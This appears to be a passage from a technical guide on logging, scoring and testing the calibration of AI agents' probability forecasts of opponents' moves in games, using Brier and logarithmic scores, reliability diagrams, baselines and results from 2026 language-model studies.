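| Agent's action | Hold |
| Outcome | Yields |

The two models' predictions differ only for rounds right after a Press, which so far are rounds 3 and 5. The opponent yielded in round 3 and resisted in round 5. Model A gives that sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and model B gives it 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so their weights are in the ratio 16 to 24, or 40% to 60%. Round 7 also follows a Press, so the forecast for "yields" is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%.

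Recording only a point prediction or only the leading model would have lost this information. The point prediction "yields" would have been correct, but it would not have shown that Press loses about 2.2 points on average when the chance of yielding is 56%. Under Model B, the leading model, that chance is 40%, so anyone who saw only that model would have expected the opponent to resist.

Some of the other fields are easy to get wrong. The history should be the text the model received, because many programs shorten or summarise earlier rounds before sending them to the model. The list of actions has to cover everything that could happen. In a negotiation, "accept" and "refuse" leave out a counter-offer, and even a longer list needs an "other" entry. If two computers supply the times, their clocks may disagree, so a shared sequence number is safer. The developer should keep the model's original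 reply in case the program that extracts the prediction makes a mistake.

Todasco's published records are much shorter. Each entry has the round, the question, the model being predicted, a yes or no, a stake if the model placed a bet, and a reason of about 20 words. A short reason can help a developer find mistakes, but it may not be what produced the prediction.

### Revisions, untested conditions and failed replies

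An agent may change its forecast before the opponent moves, for example after receiving a message. The program should add the new forecast as a separate entry and keep the old one. If it overwrites the old forecast, nobody can check whether revising helped, and a forecast that used later information can look like an early one.

The developer also has to decide in advance which forecast counts. On Metaculus, a forecast stands until its author changes it, and the usual score is an average weighted by how long each forecast stood. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* also describes a "spot" score, which uses only the forecast in force at a set moment. A spot score suits a move made in seconds, where the last forecast before a fixed deadline should count, because an average over time would mostly measure how quickly the computer replied. In a negotiation that lasts days, averaging rewards an agent for being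 right early.

Averaging can go wrong if a question can resolve early in only one way. For example, "Will the opponent walk out before round 10?" can resolve early only as yes. If the average covered only the rounds before the answer was known, an agent could score well by forecasting nearly 100% at the start and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by fixing the weight of each period in advance. In this example, each of the ten planned rounds would keep a weight of one-tenth even if the opponent left in round 3.

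Some forecasts depend on what the agent does. If the opponent sees a demand before replying, the agent needs one forecast for Press and another for Hold. Suppose the agent forecasts a 55% chance that the opponent will yield to Press, but then chooses Hold. Nobody finds out how the opponent would have responded to Press, so the forecast is void and should not be scored. Metaculus likewise annuls the question in a conditional pair whose condition did not come true, and scores the other normally.

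Voiding is fair, but it leaves a skewed sample. An agent that presses only when it is confident will never test its forecasts of 55%, and good calibration at 90% is little evidence that those forecasts are calibrated too. One solution is for the agent to press at random in a small share of rounds where a loss would not matter much.

Failed replies need different treatment, because the agent had a question to answer and did not answer it. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of questions about future events, requires every AI system to answer every question. It treats a missing forecast as the system's error and fills in a naive one, which is 50% for questions drawn from datasets. Leaving failures out can make an agent look much better than it is. If an agent gives 80 usable predictions in 100 rounds and 72 are right, its accuracy is 90% on the usable replies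 but 72% over all rounds.

Studies of language models often drop failures. Kim and Kang removed replies their program could not read, about 10% of replies in the worst case. Todasco replaced one predicting model with another after it repeatedly failed to finish the betting task, but kept and flagged three runs that slightly broke the betting limit. Dropping failures may be reasonable for comparing two prompts, but someone choosing an agent to deploy would want to know about them.

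Filling in a forecast for an unusable reply can also inflate the score. An agent that is confidently wrong half the time would get a better probability score if it sent nonsense and was assigned 50%. The failure rate should therefore appear next to the score, along with the rate of replies that need repair, such as probabilities that sum to 110%. The program can rescale those probabilities by a rule set in advance, as long as it keeps the original reply and marks the change.

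### What carries over from forecasting tournaments

ForecastBench records forecasts before anyone knows the answers, so forecasters can't copy the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems now roughly match people with outstanding forecasting records. This doesn't show that the same systems can predict an opponent's moves. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark has only yes/no questions and doesn't test how forecasters update. Predicting an opponent's moves even in rock-paper-scissors requires a probability for each of the three options, revised after every round.

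Recording a prediction before the opponent's move is known is easier when the move comes within seconds. The main risk is that the program already has the move when the model makes its prediction. For example, a simulator might calculate both moves at once and include the opponent's in the data it sends to the agent. Replays of old games are riskier because the model may have seen them in training, and Paleka and colleagues warn that developers' published training cut-off dates are unreliable.

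The choice of replays can also give answers away. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knew someone was grading the question in 2025 could infer that she had died and the answer was no. Similarly, if a developer replays only negotiations that ended in a deal, the agent can learn that someone always gives way eventually.

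Tournament prizes can reward forecasters for misreporting their probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that Metaculus tournaments gave people a reason to do this, because it could improve their chance of a top place. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem when many questions depend on one unknown, such as who wins an election. A forecaster who treats one result as certain will do very well or very badly, and has a better chance of coming first than someone who reports their actual uncertainty.

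The results of twenty rounds against one opponent can all depend on a single unknown, such as whether it plays tit-for-tat. A developer who tries ten prompts against that opponent and keeps the best-scoring one may therefore be choosing an overconfident prompt that happened to be right. Testing against many different opponents makes this less likely, but adding rounds against the same one doesn't help much.

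Other practices from forecasting tournaments matter less here. A game server can settle most forecasts without a human judge, although in free-form negotiation a person or another model still has to decide whether a message was a refusal. There is usually no crowd forecast of an opponent's move to compare with. However, Metaculus' rule that forecasts on yes/no questions must be between 0.1% and 99.9% is easy to copy. The rule exists because a forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

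### When an agent rereads its own predictions

Prediction records are used to evaluate an agent, but many agents also read their earlier notes before choosing a move. Suppose an agent forecasts a 56% chance that its opponent will yield, but saves only "the opponent will yield" to its memory. A few rounds later, that note may appear next to real observations such as "the opponent yielded in round 4", with nothing to show that it was a guess.

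Even an accurate note can make the agent overconfident if the agent counts it as new evidence. In the example above, the history made model B 1.5 times as likely as model A, or 60% to 40%. If the agent stores "model B fits better" and later counts that note as separate evidence of the same strength, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which puts model B at 69%. If it counts the note twice more, model B reaches about 84% without any new moves by the opponent.

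Wording affects how much weight a model gives to a sentence. Jhang presented the same information either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". Presenting it as learned moved the model's probabilities further in 13 of the 15 configurations, by an average of 2.0 to 8.9 points. This is only indirect evidence about memory, because the sentences were not the models' own predictions. Labelling a note as a guess may help, but research cited by Kim and Kang found that a chat model gave more weight to its own answers than to identical ones credited to the user. The label "you predicted" could therefore increase the weight the model gives to the note.

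It is safer to keep predictions and observations in separate stores and to make each new prediction from the observed moves. If the agent needs to see an old prediction, it should get the full probabilities, the round in which it made them and the move the opponent then made.

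## Scoring the predictions and testing their calibration

A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a probability forecast based on what the opponent did. The average score over many rounds shows how good the forecasts were. Researchers mostly use two rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade weather forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed. Applied to an opponent's move, the score is:

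summed Brier score = Σ (pⱼ − oⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the probability the forecast gave to action j, and oⱼ is 1 if the opponent took that action and 0 if it did not. The sum runs over all the opponent's possible actions. Lower scores are better. A correct forecast made with certainty scores 0, and a wrong one made with certainty scores 2.

When the opponent has only two actions, the two squared errors are always equal, so many researchers keep just one. This *one-component* form runs from 0 to 1 and is half the summed form. If an agent gives "yields" a probability of 70% and the opponent yields, the one-component score is 0.3² = 0.09 and the summed score is 0.18.

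The two forms of the Brier score are easy to confuse, so anyone who publishes a score should say which form they used. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had a language model watch games of rock-paper-scissors and forecast the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. They used the summed form but averaged it with two other measures as if it ran from 0 to 1, so it could count for up to twice as much as they intended.

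The logarithmic score depends only on p, the probability that the forecast gave to the action the opponent took. The score is −ln p, and lower is better. A probability of 70% gives a score of 0.36, 10% gives 2.30 and 1% gives 4.61. A probability of zero gives an infinite score.

The sign convention for scores varies between papers. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most later work treats them as penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). All the scores below are also penalties, so lower is better.

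### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse on average. Both scores are strictly proper, and for the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to show it. Suppose an agent believes its opponent will yield with probability q but reports p. Its expected one-component score is:

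q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If an agent believes an event has probability q and reports p, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, because the report affects only the first term. For example, an agent that believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. The expected logarithmic score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest when p equals q.

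Other rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration. One such rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the action the opponent took. If an agent believes that one of two possible actions is 70% likely, it would score 0.58 on average by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this rule is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

Using a proper scoring rule matters because developers choose prompts and train models based on the scores, and an improper rule would lead them to select for overconfidence. A proper rule does not make a deployed language model's forecasts honest, since the model usually has no information that they are being scored.

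### An agent that is right 60% of the time

Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors correctly predicts its opponent's next move in 60% of rounds. The program could store each prediction as certain, or as 60% for the predicted move and 20% for each of the other two. The table compares both with a forecast that gives each move a one-third chance.

| Forecast | Summed Brier, named move correct | Summed Brier, named move wrong | Average Brier | Average logarithmic score |
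|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | Infinite |
| One-third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 60/20/20 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.95 |

The agent that claims certainty scores worse than a forecaster who knows nothing about the opponent, even though it predicts the right move almost twice as often as chance. Brier warned weather forecasters in 1950 that they would fool no one but themselves if they gave only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them.

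The 60/20/20 forecast averages 0.56 however the misses are divided between the other two moves, because it gives both the same probability. It matches the actual frequencies only if the misses split evenly. If the misses were all the same move and the agent knew which, it could report 60/40/0 and average 0.48.

Under the logarithmic score, a single miss makes the certain forecaster's average permanently infinite. A minimum probability like the one Metaculus sets avoids this, but the result depends heavily on the minimum chosen. The certain forecaster would average about 1.9 with a minimum of 1% and about 2.8 with a minimum of 0.1%.

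*Instrumenting Failure* encountered the same difficulty. Its language models gave zero probability to some hidden states that were possible and positive probability to others that were not, which makes logarithmic distances infinite. The study instead used *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and can't exceed 1. This works when the correct probabilities are known, but against a single observed move, the distance is 1 minus the probability given to that move, so it rewards exaggeration as the improper rule above does.

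The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores depends on which mistakes matter. An agent choosing between two actions will switch at a break-even probability that depends on its payoffs. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score weights all break-even probabilities equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. So the logarithmic score suits an agent for which an unlikely move would be a disaster. For most other purposes the Brier score is easier to work with, because one bad forecast can't dominate the average.

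### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The average Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell one situation from another. A standard formula separates the two in the one-component score. It starts by grouping together all the forecasts that gave the same probability. For each group k, pₖ is the stated probability, qₖ is how often the event happened and wₖ is the group's share of all forecasts. The overall frequency of the event is ȳ. Then:

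Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first sum, called *reliability*, measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. The second, *resolution*, is large when the event is much more frequent in some groups than in others. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on how often the event happened.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula in two steps. The algebra in the previous section shows that each group's average score is (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). The weighted average of qₖ(1 − qₖ) is the variation within groups, which equals the total variation, ȳ(1 − ȳ), minus the variation between groups.

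Suppose an agent makes 100 forecasts of whether its opponent will yield. In 50 of them it gives a 90% chance, and the opponent yields 35 times. In the other 50 it gives a 60% chance, and the opponent yields 30 times. The opponent yields 65% of the time overall.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.6)² | 0.02 |
| Resolution | 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.65)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.65)² | 0.0025 |
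| Uncertainty | 0.65 × 0.35 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 | 0.245 |

A forecaster who said 65% every time would have scored 0.2275, which is better. The agent found a real difference between the two kinds of situation, but it was small (70% against 60%), and the agent overstated it. In general, forecasts beat the constant average only if their resolution is larger than their reliability term (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013).

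A developer could also repair the reliability term. If the program changed every 90% to 70%, that term would fall to zero and the score to 0.225, slightly better than the constant forecast's. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that a program can make this kind of correction during play. Each time the agent gives a probability, the program replaces it with how often the predicted move occurred on earlier occasions when the agent gave that probability. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the reliability term, whatever the opponent does. The agent needs to reuse the same few probabilities, or the program will have hardly any earlier occasions to learn from.

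Poor resolution is harder to fix than poor calibration. Foster and Hart illustrate this with weather that alternates between rain and sun, and the same applies to an opponent that alternates between yielding and resisting. An agent that forecasts a 50% chance of yielding every round is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. An agent that has noticed the pattern but forecasts 75% and 25% is badly calibrated, yet it scores 0.0625, and replacing its 75% with 100% and its 25% with 0% would bring the score to 0. Relabelling can't improve the 50% forecasts in this way, because they don't distinguish the rounds in which the opponent yields from those in which it resists.

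Language models can come close to producing such forecasts. Ghosh and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence stayed near their average success rate of about 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, the confidence never rose above 50% after adjustment for calibration.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score, including the logarithmic score, splits into the same three parts.

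### The floor set by a random opponent

Even a perfect forecaster cannot fully predict an opponent that randomises. If an opponent yields at random 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 70% every round, and its one-component score averages 0.21. In rock-paper-scissors, the lowest achievable average summed score is 0.67 against an opponent that randomises evenly, and 0.185 against a bot that follows a rule in 90% of rounds and otherwise picks one of the other two moves at random.

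A score of 0.60 would therefore be poor against the 90% bot, while against the even randomiser it could only be luck. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from the same set of cases. If a developer tests one agent against easy opponents and another against hard ones, the difference in their scores may only reflect the difference in opponents.

With a simulated opponent, the developer can remove this floor by scoring forecasts against the probability the program uses to choose the opponent's move. Suppose the true chance of yielding is 70% and the agent forecasts 60%. The squared error is 0.01 against the true probability, but averages 0.22 against the actual moves, of which 0.21 is the floor. Xie and colleagues report both kinds of error for their hide-and-seek opponents.

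Scoring against the known probability also requires much less data. If one forecaster says 60% and another correctly says 70%, the developer needs about 340 rounds of observed moves before the difference in their average scores is twice its standard error. Scoring against the known probability gives the exact difference in every round. If the opponent is another language model, nobody knows its probabilities, but a developer who controls it can estimate them by running it many times from the same history.

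### The calibration test

A developer can test the calibration of recorded forecasts in six steps:

1. Choose an event, such as "the opponent yields", and collect every forecast of it with its outcome.
2. Group forecasts with equal or similar probabilities, and plot how often the event happened in each group against the group's average forecast.
3. Summarise the gaps in a calibration error.
4. Work out how large that error would be by chance if the agent were perfectly calibrated.
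5. Put intervals on the results by resampling whole matches.
6. Repeat the test for each opponent, each stage of play and each predicted action.

The plot in step 2 is a *reliability diagram*. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal, and points below it mean the event happened less often than forecast. Brier published an early table of this sort for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster had given rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained half the time.

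The shape of the diagram can depend on how the forecasts are grouped. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) plots the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups, or *bins*, and the diagrams look different. The paper proposes an alternative called CORP, which derives the groups from the data by merging neighbouring forecasts whenever the event was less frequent after the higher forecast than after the lower one.

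Language models reuse a few round numbers, which can make the measured calibration error depend heavily on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most of their stated confidences fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. In one test of GPT-5.2, going from 10 bins to 20 changed the calibration error by about 13%, because large blocks of answers moved across a bin boundary. If an agent uses only a few distinct probabilities, the simplest solution is to give each one its own bin.

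#### Calibration error and sample size

Calibration is usually summarized by the *binned calibration error*, also called expected calibration error or ECE. It is the average absolute gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of forecasts. In the example of 100 forecasts, the gaps are 20 points and 0, so the error is 10 points. It is also useful to report the gap with its sign, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) does for language models. In the example, the average forecast was 75% and the overall frequency was 65%, so the signed gap is +10 points, which indicates overconfidence about yielding.

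Binned error can miss serious mistakes. Suppose one bin contains 50 forecasts of 82%, of which 49 came true, and 50 forecasts of 98%, of which 41 came true. The average forecast is 90% and the event happened 90% of the time, so the bin shows no error, although both groups of forecasts were off by 16 points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes this weakness, and *Instrumenting Failure* does not report binned error because of it.

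In small samples, the calculation more often overstates calibration error. It ignores signs, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Even if an agent's 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in a group of 20 will differ from 70% by about 8 percentage points on average. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model with samples of 200 and 15 bins, and the standard method consistently reported large calibration errors.

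*The Confidence Trap* (2026) tested how sample size affects a language model's measured calibration error by drawing repeated samples from 771 test items. The average error was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation fell much more, from 0.038 to 0.008, though partly because samples of 500 from 771 items overlap heavily. Small samples can also inflate the error by different amounts for different models, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out, so comparing two agents on the same number of rounds does not cancel out the inflation.

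Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of forecasts gave less biased results than bins of equal width. They also recommend estimators that correct for the bias. A simpler check is to simulate a perfectly calibrated agent. A program draws a random outcome for each recorded forecast at its stated probability, then computes the calibration error. After repeating this a few thousand times, the developer can see whether the agent's real error is larger than chance would produce with that many forecasts.

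#### Intervals for a single probability

The binomial distribution can be used to test one group of predictions. Suppose an agent gave a probability of 90% on 20 occasions and was right on 15. A perfectly calibrated agent would get 15 or fewer right about 4% of the time. That is reason for suspicion but not proof, particularly if the developer checked several groups. With ten independent groups and a 5% threshold for each, at least one will fail 40% of the time even when all are calibrated. If the agent had been right 75 times out of 100, the chance of a calibrated agent doing that badly or worse would be below 1 in 50,000.

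Twenty forecasts made at 90% confidence are too few to show underconfidence. Even getting all 20 right would be weak evidence of it, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do so about 12% of the time.

#### Resampling whole matches

Rounds in the same match share an opponent, so they are usually not independent. Suppose 70% of opponents always yield and the rest never do, and an agent forecasts 70% in every round. After 20 matches of 50 rounds, the developer has 1,000 outcomes but only 20 independent observations, one per opponent. Treating the rounds as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for the frequency of yielding, when the correct figure is about 10 points.

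The solution is to compute the score's interval by resampling complete matches. Given 20 recorded matches, the program draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the rounds of each and recomputes the score. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Xie and colleagues used this method with up to 20,000 draws. More draws don't make up for having few matches, and Xie and colleagues gave no such intervals for the forecast errors in a pilot of six matches.

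The rule about dependence has one exception. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) uses the fact that when every forecast is the true probability given the history so far, forecast errors in different rounds are uncorrelated, even if the opponent reacts to earlier moves. The 4% figure above is therefore a valid test of whether 90% was the right probability given everything that had happened, but it doesn't provide an interval for how wrong an imperfect agent is.

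#### Checks within subgroups

An agent's forecasts can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated in each situation. Suppose its 70% forecasts come true 90% of the time against one opponent and 50% of the time against another. If it makes equal numbers of these forecasts against each, they come true 70% of the time overall. *Predictions as statements and decisions* shows formally that forecasts can pass a check grouped by stated probability and another grouped by situation, yet fail a check grouped by both.

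An agent that predicts opponents can usefully divide its predictions in three ways in particular. Dividing them by opponent shows whether the agent recognises different strategies. Dividing them into early and late rounds shows whether its confidence grows at the same pace as its knowledge. Dividing them by predicted action can reveal a bias towards one action. In the Press/Hold game, an agent may be overconfident when it predicts "yields" and underconfident when it predicts "resists". These errors may cancel out on average, but only the overconfidence will lose it 10 points.

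Dividing the forecasts into more groups leaves fewer in each and raises the chance of a false alarm, so the developer should choose the groups before looking at the results. *Instrumenting Failure* withholds scores from any group with fewer than 30 usable rows. This is a reasonable minimum, but with 30 forecasts at 70%, the standard error is still 8 percentage points.

### Baselines

A score needs something to compare it with. The developer should compute at least three simple forecasts on the same rounds:

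- The *uniform* forecast gives every action the same probability. An agent that can't beat it has done worse than someone who knows only the list of actions.
- The *constant* forecast repeats the frequencies from earlier matches. It shows how much the agent could have achieved without looking at the current game. The frequencies must come from other data, because, as Brier noted, a real forecaster doesn't know in advance how often each outcome will occur.
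- The *past-frequency* forecast counts the opponent's moves so far in the match. Adding one to every count prevents zeros. If the opponent has played rock six times and the other moves twice each, the forecast is 7/13 for rock and 3/13 for each of the others, or about 54%, 23% and 23%.

Forecasts based on past frequency are often hard to beat. Against an opponent that plays rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, with no further pattern, the best possible summed score is 0.56. Counting moves gets within about 0.02 of that after 20 rounds. A language model that scores 0.60 after the same number of rounds comfortably beats the uniform forecast but does worse than counting, which takes only a few lines of code. An agent can beat the count by a clear margin only if the opponent's moves depend on something, such as the previous round, and the agent finds out what it is.

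The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In *Instrumenting Failure*, the models' stated beliefs about hidden cards and dice closed 16% to 29% of the gap between a uniform guess and the correct beliefs. But on average they were further from the correct beliefs than a baseline that used the starting odds and never updated them.

Some researchers report a *skill score*, such as 1 minus the ratio of the score to its baseline. It is easy to read because 1 means perfect forecasts and 0 means no improvement over the baseline. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such skill scores are generally improper, although for the Brier score the problem becomes smaller as the number of forecasts grows. Comparing agents on the plain score is safer, with the skill score given only as a description.

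### Forecasts the agent acted on

The forecasts that affect an agent's payoff are those it acts on, and they can be worse than the rest. Suppose an agent in the Press/Hold game forecasts an 80% chance of yielding in 100 rounds, and the opponent yields in 80 of them. The agent looks perfectly calibrated. The record of its own actions shows something different:

| Agent's action | Rounds | Opponent yielded | Frequency |
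|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Hold | 60 | 54 | 90% |

At 80%, Press would earn 1.2 points on average, slightly more than the 1 point from Hold. At 65%, it loses 0.9 points on average. The agent pressed in the wrong rounds, and the overall calibration test did not reveal this.

This can happen even though both sides move at the same time. For example, the agent might tend to press just after the opponent yields, which is also when the opponent tends to resist. The agent's action then carries information that its forecast missed. If the agent's choice depended only on the stated probability, every 80% forecast would lead to the same action, and this kind of gap could not appear.

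A different error arises when an agent compares several options and picks the most promising. Suppose a negotiating agent has three possible demands, each with a 60% chance of success, and estimates the chances at 50%, 60% and 70%. Its estimates are right on average, but it will choose the demand it rated at 70%, which is 10 points too high. This error tends to grow with the number of options, because at least one estimate is more likely to be far too optimistic.

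The developer should therefore draw a separate reliability diagram for the rounds in which the agent took the risky action, and compare it with the other rounds at the same stated probability. This comparison is possible only if the prediction is about the same event in both groups, which it isn't when the opponent sees the agent's action before moving.

### Recorded histories and live play

A developer can test an agent's forecasts on recorded games or while the agent is playing. With recorded games, every agent sees the same histories, and its forecasts can't change what comes next. The developer can therefore compare two agents fairly, round by round, and can detect even small differences because each round is equally difficult for both.

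However, the opponent in those histories was facing a different player. If that player rarely chose Press, the games contain little evidence about how the opponent reacts to it. An agent that often chooses Press will soon reach situations that the test hardly covered, and an opponent that learns will adapt to the new behaviour.

Live play includes these reactions, but it makes scores harder to compare. Two agents that play the same opponent will have different histories after the first time they choose differently, even if the opponent uses the same random seed. One agent may also make its own forecasting easier. Against a bot that counters the player's last move in 90% of rounds, an agent that always plays rock can forecast paper at 90% every time. It will reach the best possible Brier score without showing that it could predict the bot after any other move. (It will also lose most rounds.)

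Both tests are worth running, because recorded histories are better for choosing between prompts or models, while live play shows whether the chosen agent stays calibrated once the opponent responds to it. In live play, each agent's baselines have to be computed on the histories it produced, since these may be easier or harder to predict than average.

Foster and Vohra (1997) prove in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that if two players meet repeatedly, and each makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and plays the best response to them, their long-run behaviour settles into *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, neither player could gain by replacing one of its moves with another whenever it comes up, given what the other player does on those occasions. Such an equilibrium need not be good for either player, so two well-calibrated agents can still get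 stuck in mutual defection.

### Calibration without understanding

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can, in the long run, be calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing anything about what produces it. Hart recounts that several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result couldn't be true, and it appeared seven years after the first version.

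The randomness is essential because an opponent can defeat a forecaster who doesn't use it, as *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes. The opponent works out the forecast in advance, then yields if the stated chance of yielding is below 50% and resists otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. An opponent with a copy of the language model could do this if the model is set to give the same answer to the same prompt.

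Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the events. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, it could be calibrated by announcing the true probability each time, rounded to the nearest value on a fixed scale. So every opponent strategy has a calibrated reply. The minimax theorem for games with finitely many strategies then implies that one randomised forecasting strategy works against every opponent, even one that remembers all past forecasts and tries to make the forecasts miscalibrated.

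Hart's version of the guarantee requires N³ rounds for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 rounds for an error of 10 percentage points and a million for an error of 1 point. Few agents play the same opponent that long, and a language model is unlikely to arrive at such a procedure by chance. A simpler way for it to achieve similarly low calibration error is to always give a probability close to the move's average frequency.

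*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from procedures that contain no information. Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score instead, because it also depends on resolution, which the theorem does not guarantee. If an opponent alternates between yielding and resisting, a forecaster that has missed the pattern can still bring its calibration error close to zero, but its Brier score will stay near 0.25 until it learns to distinguish odd rounds from even ones.

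## What tests of language models' predictions have found

Several studies from 2026 tested language models' predictions in games where the researchers could check them against the truth. The models' stated probabilities were often less accurate than a fixed guess that ignored the game. Results are much better on questions about public events, where the best AI systems now roughly match expert human forecasters.

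### Opponents with known probabilities

The hide-and-seek game of Xie and colleagues gives the cleanest measurements, because the researchers can score each forecast against the opponent's true probability of choosing each action. The three main opponents all learn during a match. The first estimates how often the player picks each action. The second assumes that the player learns the way the first opponent does, and the third allows for a player who reasons one level deeper than that.

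In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to state the true probability. The prompt gave the opponent's type and settings as well as the history. Training reduced the model's mean squared error on 60 matches it had not seen from 0.081 to 0.010. A constant forecast of 50% scored 0.059. An error of 0.010 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points, and an error of 0.059 to a typical miss of 24 points.

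The researchers then left the opponent's type and settings out of the prompt. On a new set of matches, this raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. The model could work out the probability for an opponent described to it but was much worse at recognising the opponent from its moves. Further training with the description missing from half the examples reduced the error without a description to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the description always present. The improvement was in forecasts about the two more sophisticated opponents, while forecasts about the simplest one got worse.

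GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, had similar trouble. Xie and colleagues showed it histories from 24 matches and asked for two numbers, the probability of the opponent's next action and the opponent's own estimate of what the player would do. GPT-5.4's reports of that estimate had a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.013 for always answering 50%. Always answering 50% was hard to beat because the opponents' estimates were seldom far from it. A forecaster that tracked the changes in those estimates but exaggerated them could still have a larger error. Asking for the estimate also did not clearly improve the forecast of the action, which had an error of 0.059 with the extra question and 0.064 without it.

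The histories contained enough information for a better forecast, since a predictor the researchers had trained on other matches reached 0.019 on these histories.

GPT-5.4 did well when it had less to infer. Given the opponents' exact rules, it calculated the action probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions. Giving it the opponent's true estimate raised its share of best actions from 66.7% to 96.3% in the test described earlier. It did much worse with estimates taken from other matches, so the improvement depended on which estimate it received, not just on receiving one.

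Much of the prediction in this game follows from the supplied estimate, though. A seeker that expects the player to hide on the left will probably look on the left, and an agent can apply that rule without understanding its opponent more deeply. The test also used recorded matches, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5.4 would gain in live play.

### Better play without better forecasts

Training can raise an agent's payoff while its forecasts stay poor. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the best reply, which included no probabilities. Against the most sophisticated of the three opponents, its average payoff over a 50-round match rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. A second version, also trained to name the opponent's strategy and next action, improved its payoff in both roles too. But on six recorded matches, the error of that version's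 action probabilities fell from 0.168 before training to 0.131 after, while always predicting 50% would have given an error of 0.052.

In a small reinforcement-learning run, the seeker's average payoff improved from −13.7 to −4.3, while the share of opponent actions it predicted correctly fell from 70% to 60%. These results come from six matches, and the hider's payoff got worse. Another run rewarded the model both for accurate forecasts and for acting consistently with them, but the model learned only to be consistent. Its prediction, stated best reply and action agreed more than 99% of the time, while its forecasts had an error of 0.117 on new matches, compared with 0.078 for the constant forecast.

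Larger models did not reliably play better. Against the same sophisticated opponent, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost an average of 13.0 points per match as seeker and 16.1 as hider, while the 3-billion-parameter version lost 4.9 as seeker and 11.1 as hider.

Asking a model for a prediction before it acts also had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.4's payoff by 9.0 points per match when the model played the hider, but made no clear difference when it played the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 to 32 points lower when asked for a prediction while playing an opponent that repeats winning moves and switches after losing ones. The runs being compared also differed in their prompts and software, which may explain part of that drop.

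### High confidence about a hidden chess piece

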